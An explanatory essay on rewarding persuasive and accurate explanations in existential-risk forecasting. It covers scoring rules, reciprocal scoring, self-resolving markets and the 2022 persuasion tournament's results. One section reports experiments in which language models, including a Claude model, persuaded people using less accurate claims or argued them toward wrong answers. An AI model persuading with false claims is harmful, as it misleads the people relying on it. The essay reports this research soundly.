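# Rewarding persuasive and informative explanations for existential-risk forecasts

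## Why forecasts of existential risk need scored explanations

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournaments took place in the 2010s, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others used them to find "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. Forecasters in those tournaments, many with no expertise in the subject, outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information, as Ruhl (2022) recounts in *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock*.

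Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that existing forecasting tournaments suit these risks badly, and proposed a new kind. They wanted tournaments to start rewarding people for spotting early warnings and for writing explanations that help policymakers tell a real warning from a distraction. They also wanted people who do this well to have more say in policy debates.

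### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The 2022 paper uses a version that doubles these numbers. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecaster gets −0.36 for rain and −1.20 for a dry day, and scores closer to zero are better.

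Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If she exaggerates to 100%, she expects 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, she would expect 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one, so she would do better by overstating her confidence. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. Even under a proper rule, contestants may do better by misreporting their beliefs when only the top scorer wins a prize. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues) disproved the common belief that adding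 more events removes this problem.

The choice between Brier and log scores matters more when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose one person gives 1% to a catastrophe, another gives 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Anyone who said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. Karger and colleagues recommended log scoring for this reason. They rejected a proposal to penalize forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it. They thought policymakers could weigh the two errors differently once they had an honest forecast, and that skewing the score would damage the forecasters' credibility.

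### What accuracy leaves out

A scoring rule is of little help if the score arrives too late. A forecaster who gives a probability for 2070 gets no feedback until 2070, so policymakers in 2030 can't use her result to judge whether to trust her. Extinction would also leave nobody to pay or collect the prize. Lehmann (2025) compares this last problem to asking an adviser for the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter, when the firm can pay her only if it survives. Her best answer is zero, whatever she believes. The comparison appears in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward reports that nobody can check.

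Even a well-founded number would persuade few people by itself. Karger and colleagues observed that a bare "42%" frustrates people because they want to know what the number means and what it is based on. Ruhl reported that policymakers using forecasting platforms had the same difficulty. Ruhl worked for Founders Pledge, a charity whose members funded the 2022 paper.

A forecaster with a bad theory can still score well, so it isn't enough to find the most accurate forecasters and adopt their explanations. Two people might each give a 2% chance of nuclear war next year, one because she thinks leaders fear retaliation and the other because he thinks the warheads have decayed and won't go off. If there is no nuclear war that year, both get the same excellent score. A forecaster with a good theory can also score badly. Someone might correctly work out that a certain kind of laboratory accident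 happens one year in ten and so say 10%. If the accident happens that year, she scores far worse than a colleague who said 50% because he had no idea. This kind of luck would mostly even out over hundreds of questions, but there aren't hundreds of questions about extinction.

Karger and colleagues turned to intersubjective metrics, which measure how well a forecaster predicts other forecasters' judgments. They regarded these metrics as a "silver standard", with real outcomes as the gold standard. They thought such a metric deserves trust only if it demonstrably reduces noise or bias in forecasts, or helps to predict things that people can later check.

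### Reciprocal scoring

Their main tool is reciprocal scoring. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records and randomly assign them to two teams that cannot talk to each other. Both teams get the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The members of each team research and debate the question, then each predicts the other team's median forecast. The organizers pay each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median. Everyone learns the result within days.

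Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives an intuition for why people playing this game would try to find the truth. The truth can be a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, gives an example with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if their answers match. On the pandemic question, each can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are equilibria. If everyone else says 0, for example, nobody gains by answering differently. To rule out the low-effort equilibria, the paper adds two assumptions. Everyone knows that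 at least one player, Anna, always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work would lead all of them to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the work themselves. This holds for any number of players, even if they don't know which of them is Anna.

Careful people's estimates of existential risk differ by large factors, so it is a strong assumption that careful work leads everyone to one answer.

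The 2021 paper also has a more general model. Each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the true value θ, and more effort e makes the signal more precise. She then chooses a forecast f to maximize

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. Since the others' signals are also centred on the truth, both come out equal to her own signal, and she reports it honestly. A larger prize makes precision worth more and so buys more effort. But the result depends on the signals being unbiased. If every forecaster has read the same misleading evidence, all the signals shift by the same amount, f and f̄ shift together, and the prize term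 is exactly what it was before. Nobody loses any money by sharing the error.

The scheme fails more directly when one team knows the other's opinions. If a team knows that the other is made up of China hawks who constantly worry about biological war, its members can skip the research and answer as a hawk would. Karger and colleagues therefore called it critical that neither team can guess the other's prior views, and they relied on superforecasters partly because they care about their reputation for accuracy.

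Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has found an important article in an obscure language may ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This remedy works much less well for a domain expert's specialist knowledge than for an article anyone might find, and Lehmann (2024) warned in an earlier version of the same review that experts may hold such knowledge back.

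Participants could also cheat. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number to avoid the work. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggested keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions and adding more teams. To discourage laziness, they would require visible contributions to the team's debate and hold contests within each team for the best written reasoning.

### The 2021 test

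The 2021 paper reports two studies. The randomized one had 1,284 participants after exclusions, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. In early June 2021, each participant forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the S&P 500 and the temperature in New York. They gave five percentiles for each, from the 5th to the 95th. One group (the "Brier" group) competed for $100 prizes and was judged on closeness to the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes but was judged on closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The table gives median errors in standard deviations, measured from the control group's mean, so lower numbers are better.

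| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error over all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40) and better than the control group (p = 0.001) on the central estimate, the main measure. The Brier group had a small but significant lead across all five percentiles (p = 0.03). That lead may overstate its advantage, because the measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, which favours narrow ranges whether or not they are justified.

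A bigger reservation, which Lehmann pointed out, is that the participants never faced a team of their equals. They predicted the answers of a separate panel that they had good reason to think was more accurate than they were. The instructions also told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. So the study gives decent evidence that, on questions that resolve within a month, people work as hard to match a trusted panel as to match reality, but it doesn't show that two equal teams would find the honest equilibrium without help.

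The other study did use two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters with excellent track records. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, each team predicted the other's forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19 under existing policies and under 13 hypothetical ones, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83.

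They also underestimated the pandemic. Their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, their median was about 110,000 and their 95th percentile was 300,000, but deaths had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The policy rankings could still be right, since these errors concern the overall death toll, but they show how far wrong a group of excellent forecasters can be together. Karger and colleagues conceded in 2022 that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions.

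In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and they estimated the average difference at 15%. Respondents' reasons included two that the designers had worried about: they suspected that the other team was biased, and they believed they had information the other team lacked.

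There is little later evidence. Lehmann describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) that tested a related method, proxy scoring, on low-probability events. Proxy scoring rewards people according to how close their forecasts are to a combination of other people's forecasts. It improved accuracy over simply asking people for forecasts, by about as much as Brier scoring did. This is encouraging because existential-risk forecasts also involve low probabilities. Lehmann still considers the evidence for the whole family of methods too sparse and weak to recommend them for practical use yet, mostly because participants struggle to understand how they earn their rewards.

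There is also some doubt about using superforecasters as the stand-in for truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between participants' views of long-run risk and their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by then. A good record on near-term questions therefore gave little guidance about whose long-run forecasts to use as the target.

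### Explanations among the four uses

The 2022 paper proposes four uses for reciprocal scoring. One is long-run forecasting, where each forecaster answers a question about the event and a matching one about the other team's median, so they get quick feedback even though the event won't resolve for decades. Another is choosing questions. Teams build trees of near-term events leading to a long-run outcome, and organizers prefer events that would shift forecasts of that outcome a lot and bring forecasters closer to agreement. A third is evaluating policies, where teams predict each other's estimates of how much a measure would reduce the risk if a government adopted it immediately.

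The remaining use is scoring explanations. Each team nominates the explanations it expects to move the other team's forecasts in the right direction, and an explanation earns credit for how much it improves its readers' accuracy on average. Karger and colleagues thought the danger of shared error was worse for policies, because nobody can observe what an unadopted policy would have done. If an explanation bears on a question that resolves soon, researchers can at least check whether it helped by comparing the outcome with its readers' forecasts from before and after they read it.

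## How the persuasiveness score works and where it fails

Karger and colleagues called their contest for explanations a hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament. Two teams forecast the same questions. Each team then reads the written explanations (rationales) that the other team has nominated and decides whether to revise its forecasts. Once the events have resolved, researchers check how the revisions affected accuracy, and a team gains nothing for changing many minds if the revisions made its readers less accurate.

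Readers can err by rejecting an explanation that would have improved their forecasts or by accepting one that makes their forecasts worse. The 2022 paper asks organizers to make teams equally keen to avoid both errors.

It also recommends holding the contest twice, once before events resolve and once after. In the second round, the teams know what happened and have to explain why each side's forecasts were right or wrong, and they argue about how much credibility each school of thought should gain or lose. The scoring formula works only for the first round, because nobody can improve a forecast of something that has already happened. To score the second round, organizers would need the readers' forecasts on questions that are still open.

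Karger and colleagues worried that some teams would distort their explanations for political ends, for example by exaggerating how fast extreme climate events are accelerating to build support for a carbon tax. They expected reputation to deter this, since word would spread that people who trusted the team's explanations had become less accurate. They also suggested honouring the best writers as "super-persuaders". The organizers of the tournament held later that year used their own bonus rule.

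### The formula

The persuasiveness of a rationale is the average, over everyone who reads it, of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)².

Here p is the reader's probability before reading the rationale and Δ is the change afterwards, so p + Δ is her new probability. y is the outcome, either 1 or 0. The first square is her old Brier score and the second is her new one, so a positive result means the rationale made her more accurate.

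For this score, the paper gives only the formula. The examples and derivations below are not in the paper. They come from applying algebra to the formula, except where another source is cited.

Suppose a reader's forecast rises from 40% to 55%. The writer scores 0.36 − 0.2025 = 0.1575 if the event happens and 0.16 − 0.3025 = −0.1425 if it doesn't. The sign of the score depends on whether the reader moved toward what happened.

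The writer doesn't know the outcome when she submits her rationale. Let q be her own probability for the event. The reader's old Brier score then has an expected value of p² − 2pq + q, and the new one has the same form with p + Δ in place of p. Subtracting the second from the first gives the writer's expected reward:

2Δ(q − p) − Δ².

The writer's expected score is highest when Δ = q − p, meaning the reader ends up at the writer's belief. A writer who believes 55% and faces a reader at 40% expects a score of 0.0225 if the reader moves to 55%. She expects a score of zero if the reader overshoots to 70%, and a negative score if the reader goes further. So she has no reason to exaggerate, at least if she can predict how the reader will respond.

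By the same calculation, a reader who ignores the argument and stays at 40% when 55% is right loses 0.0225 in expected accuracy, the same as a reader who accepts the argument and moves to 55% when 40% is right.

A rationale usually has many readers, whose initial forecasts differ. Suppose the writer's forecast is 40%, one reader's is 20% and another's is 60%. An argument that raises both readers' forecasts by ten points earns 0.03 from the first reader and loses 0.05 on the second. The best rationale would move both toward 40%, so the score favours arguments that help readers find the right probability over arguments that push them all in one direction.

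### Comparison with a market

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a betting rule that uses the same subtraction. The market has one public forecast, and anyone can replace it. A trader receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. She can't affect the old score, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

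Hanson's trader sets the new number herself, but the writer of a rationale depends on a reader, who may overreact. Suppose the writer believes 55% and has a vivid piece of evidence that would move a reader from 40% to 80%. She expects to lose 0.04 by sharing it, so her expected score is higher if she tones it down, or leaves it out if she can't, even if it is true and relevant.

The market also divides credit among traders. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the organizer pays only the last trader's, according to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010). If the public forecast goes from 40% to 55% to 70% and the event happens, the two traders earn 0.1575 and 0.1125. These add up to 0.27, the improvement in score from 40% to 70%.

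Rationales are harder to separate. If a reader goes through ten of them in an afternoon and then revises once, there is a single Δ, which the formula can't split among them. Organizers could ask for a new forecast after each rationale, which would make the credits add up as they do in the market. But then the order matters. If two writers make the same point, whoever is read first gets all the credit. Shuffling the order for different readers would even this out on average, but it would take a lot of forecasting. Readers also follow the news, so over weeks or months some of Δ will come from events that no writer mentioned. To remove that part, organizers would need a comparison group that hadn't read the rationale.

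Another problem arises when the reader is already right. If Δ is zero, so is the score, however good the explanation. Markets share this feature. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), a trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing for that round. That seems fair for a trader who has added no information, but less fair for an explanation, because a reader who holds the right number for poor reasons may abandon it at the next bad argument. If that argument would have moved her from a correct 40% to 55%, a good defence of 40% has prevented a loss of 0.0225 in expected accuracy, but its author gets no credit. Such a defence may also be what a policymaker wants to read.

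### Tiny probabilities

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Suppose 3% is right and a writer persuades a reader to move from 0.38% to 3%. The writer's expected reward is 0.0262², or about 0.0007, even though the reader's estimate of the risk has risen nearly eightfold. Moving a reader from 40% to 55% when 55% is right would earn an expected 0.0225, roughly 30 times as much.

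Under the log score the two moves are worth similar amounts. The expected gain from moving a reader from p to the right probability q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

As a rough measure of luck, the last two columns of the table show how many independent questions of the same kind a writer would need before her expected average gain was two standard errors above zero.

| Reader's move, to the right answer | Expected Brier gain | Expected log gain | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, log |
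|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 55% | 0.0225 | 0.046 | about 175 | about 175 |
| 0.38% to 3% | 0.0007 | 0.036 | about 680 | about 390 |

The log score corrects the size of the reward but removes only part of the noise. If the true probability is 3%, the event doesn't happen 97 times out of 100, and each time the writer who correctly argued for concern loses 0.027. The other three times she gains 2.07. A tournament with a few dozen such questions could easily end with a negative score for every good argument for concern.

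The log score also makes the penalties for the two errors unequal. A reader who stays at 0.38% when 3% is right loses 0.036 in expectation, while one who moves to 3% when 0.38% is right loses about 0.019. The penalty for wrongly dismissing a warning is nearly twice the penalty for wrongly heeding one. Many people would welcome that for existential risks, but Karger and colleagues asked for equal motivation. Organizers would also need to set a minimum allowed probability, because a single reader who moved to 0% before the event happened would make the writer's average score minus infinity.

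### When nobody will know the outcome

For extinction by 2100, organizers have no outcome y to put into the formula. The obvious substitute is a panel's median forecast, m, as in reciprocal scoring. The score for one reader then becomes (p − m)² − (p + Δ − m)².

Suppose first that the panel hasn't read the rationale. The panel and the reader both say 10%, but the writer has found a good reason to think 30% is right and convinces the reader. Her score is 0 − 0.2² = −0.04, whereas scoring her against the real outcome would have given her an expected +0.04. If she foresees this, she will withhold the argument.

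Letting the panel read the rationale creates the opposite problem. Suppose the argument moves the reader and the whole panel from 10% to 40%. The writer earns 0.3² = 0.09 whether or not the argument is good. If 10% was right, scoring her against the real outcome would have given her an expected −0.09. In general, when the reader and the panel start at the same forecast and both move by Δ, the writer earns Δ², so she is again rewarded for moving forecasts regardless of whether they become more accurate.

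Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, worked on this problem for forecasts. In their design, forecasters report one at a time and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns

Σ rᵢ log(qᵢ / qᵢ′),

where the sum covers the two possible answers, yes and no. Here q is her own forecast, q′ is the one before it and r is the final forecast. This is Hanson's rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. The final forecaster has seen every earlier report and has evidence of her own as well, so she should be the best available judge.

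An early forecaster might still try to mislead a later one. In the paper's example, the market stands at 50%. The first forecaster has weak evidence that moves her to 49%, but she could have received strong evidence that would have moved her to 99%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing and will follow her lead. If the organizers score the first forecaster only on how well she matches the second, she gets −0.693 for reporting honestly and −0.055 for claiming 99%. Lying gets her a better score because she shapes the belief she is scored against, much like the writer whose argument moves the panel.

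The remedy is to put enough forecasters between the early report and the final forecast. Each one adds independent evidence, which dilutes the early report until the early forecaster no longer gains by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues proved a bound on how many are needed. Suppose every forecaster holds one yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time. By their bound, 45 clues are enough for an early forecaster to expect the final forecast to land within one percentage point of her honest belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the number rises to 461.

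Honest reporting has been shown to be an equilibrium when there are enough later forecasters. If all the forecasters ignore their evidence and repeat the same number, everyone after the first earns zero, which discourages laziness.

That answers the self-rewarding argument, but only under strong assumptions. Forecasters must share a common prior, so that they would agree if they had the same evidence, and each must know that the others reason perfectly. Their pieces of evidence must also be independent of one another given the outcome. People who disagree about AI risk have mostly read the same papers, and many still disagree. As with reciprocal scoring, the method would not correct an error that all the forecasters share. The lone dissenter is safe in the model because the forecasters after her take her report at face value, but people who think her worldview is wrong would find that hard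 to do.

The design also pays for forecasts and doesn't involve explanations. Organizers could adapt it by scoring the change in a reader's forecast against the forecast of a much later panel that had seen the rationale, the rebuttals and any new evidence. That would penalize a flawed argument only if someone found the flaw. Srinivasan and colleagues listed experimental tests as the most important next step.

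Lehmann is more doubtful about simply running an ordinary prediction market and settling it at its own final price. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate ended that way because the replications took too long, and its prices had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets. In Lehmann's view, a market that everyone knew would settle at its own price would be a bubble, with nothing to keep the price near the truth.

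### Persuasion without accuracy

Even when it uses real outcomes, the score evaluates only the reader's final forecast. A writer who believes 55% could move a reader to that number with an invented statistic, and her expected reward would still be 0.0225. It therefore matters whether people trying to persuade tend to use accurate material.

The largest body of evidence concerns AI chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. But this instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from a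 March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

Training for persuasion had a similar effect. When the researchers had open-source models choose whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive, the replies moved opinion a further 2.3 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. About 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 16% on average.

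The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and models that made many claims got more of them wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that listeners could barely tell them apart.

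These experiments measured agreement with policies, where there is no correct answer, and participants had no financial incentive to be accurate. So they show that persuasive material can be less accurate, but not that it would make a careful forecaster's probabilities worse.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, with Karger as a coauthor) came closer to a forecasting tournament. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, some of them about future events. For each question, a persuader tried to steer them to an answer that the researchers had picked at random, right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer.

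| Persuader | Quiz takers who chose the assigned answer when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |

Persuasion was clearly more successful when it favored the right answer, although these figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Claude's lead over the humans was larger on wrong answers, partly because there was little room left to improve on right ones. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those Claude tried to persuade were more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. A bonus for changing minds would have rewarded Claude in both cases, whereas the persuasiveness score would have penalized it for arguing for the wrong answer.

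The experiment also bears on whether reputation will keep persuaders honest. Claude became less persuasive during the quiz, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that it was unreliable. The human persuaders misled people too, but their influence didn't fade. In a debate about 2100, readers would have even less chance to catch a misleading writer, because they would have no outcome to check her claims against.

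## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Karger and Tetlock tried out their plan in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which they run with Josh Rosenberg, recruited 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate change or general existential risk. (Some FRI posts swap the 89 and the 80.) In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the organizers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

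In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger described the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Participants gave probabilities and wrote rationales at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

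Every participant had to forecast the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI spending.

### What the organizers paid for

For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organizers set aside grant money to reward accuracy under a proper scoring rule. For later dates, they used a form of reciprocal scoring, in which participants were not paid directly for their own forecasts but for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast.

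Participants voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

This differs a lot from the formula that Karger and colleagues had proposed in March 2022, which rewards only improvements in readers' accuracy. A teammate can vote for an essay that left her forecast unchanged or even made it less accurate. Participants also spent the whole second stage with members of their own group, so any votes based on that stage would have favoured arguments that appealed to that group.

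Rewarding intersubjective accuracy doesn't make up for this. A superforecaster who correctly predicts that the experts will say 3% gets full credit, whether or not their arguments influenced her.

Neither the announcement nor Karger's account of the tournament mentions a group that worked without the persuasion prizes. Without such a group, the XPT can't show whether the prizes helped people persuade each other.

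### The forecasts

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the respective field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
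| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups agreed on natural causes such as asteroids, which, unlike AI, have a known base rate. If experts were simply bad at judging small probabilities, or pessimistic about everything, they should have given higher numbers there too. Karger concluded that something else must explain the gaps on AI and nuclear war.

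The two groups also agreed fairly well about what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about AI's effects. Experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament also suggests that different timelines can explain only a small part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters among them said 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that condition. The AI experts said 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed this AI would arrive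 by 2070.

Much of the debate was about what people would do with such systems. Less worried participants expected researchers to work out how to align AI with human values, and governments or companies to hold back dangerous systems. More worried participants doubted both. Some forecasters also gave extinction a low probability because an AI would have to hunt down people in remote jungles and on small islands who posed no threat to it.

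It is unclear how literally to take any of these numbers. The researchers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. They then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents picked the smallest one left. Experts and superforecasters would probably change their estimates less, but Karger's team hadn't yet shown them the list when he gave the interview in 2024.

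### How far people moved

Avital Morris, writing with the institute in 2023, said the organizers had expected discussion to bring participants to similar probabilities. But on the questions where participants had disagreed most, they disagreed nearly as much at the end.

The main possible exception was AI extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio fell from 12 to about 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, and that news during those months may have caused it. He called persuasion overall "largely a wash".

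The superforecasters' median moved away from the experts' initial position. If the experts' arguments persuaded any superforecasters, this was too rare or too weak to show up in the median.

### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior and update rationally, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

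In every situation consistent with what Anna and Bob commonly know, Anna's probability is q, since otherwise q wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event given that whole set of situations is an average of her probabilities within it, so it is also q. If Bob's probability is r, the same argument shows that the probability given this set is r. Anna and Bob share a prior, so these two probabilities are the same, and q = r.

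People can reach this point just by exchanging numbers. Suppose Anna and Bob both start at 50%, and each privately receives an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Anna's clue points to yes, so she announces 70%. Bob's clue points to no. He infers her clue from her number, sees that the two clues cancel, and announces 50%. If his clue had pointed to yes, he would have announced 84%, so Anna can tell that it pointed to no and moves to 50% too.

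XPT participants exchanged far more than numbers, yet their final forecasts differed by a factor of eight. At least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, and the common prior is an obvious candidate. Suppose two people start at 0.5% and 6% and hear an argument that both think should double the odds. They move to about 1% and 11.3%, so the gap between them grows from 5.5 to 10.3 percentage points even though they agree completely about the evidence. A failure to converge therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

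### Dropout and slow threads

Dropout is another, more ordinary explanation. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Karger considered this a big problem for measuring changes of mind because those who left might have updated if they had stayed, although he guessed that most wouldn't have.

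Dropout can also look like persuasion. If five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind. Dropout could account for the whole fall in the tournament experts' median, if the initial 6% includes people who later left. Karger did say that those who stayed "didn't change their minds much".

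Participants had many complaints about the format. One of them, Laird, said he had often changed his views in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up calls. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

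Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, though it went on for nearly three months. The organizers had spread it over 59 questions, and he would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He did change the view of one teammate, who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. That seems to have removed the objection, but McCluskey suspected that the teammate had others he never got around to describing. Karger, too, would now ask fewer questions, and he would give the debates more structure.

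The institute reported that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. This is decent evidence that laziness didn't cause the result, but weaker evidence that the format didn't, because the active participants used the same slow threads as everyone else. FRI's 2023 study tested whether closer engagement would help.

### Loyalty and expertise

One participant suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The design could easily have had this effect, since people spent a whole stage with their own group before they met the other side. To test this, the organizers would have needed some teams that were mixed from the start.

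A more common criticism is about the choice of experts. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists were worried about AI long before 2022. Karger described the experts as a convenience sample, but he also mentioned ways that selection would have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join, and three superforecasters told him they had declined because they didn't think the risks were real.

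Selection of this kind can explain why the groups started so far apart. It doesn't directly explain why they stayed apart, unless the experts also had little to teach. In the example with Anna and Bob, Bob changes his forecast because Anna's number reflects a clue he doesn't have. If he thinks she has read the same three articles as him, he learns nothing new from her number. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

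The tournament also had few specialists in machine learning. At most 23 AI experts answered the later survey's questions about AI extinction, and the organizers had recruited from think tanks as well as laboratories and companies. McCluskey saw little evidence that the experts or the superforecasters knew much about AI that he didn't. He found many superforecasters convinced that recent progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

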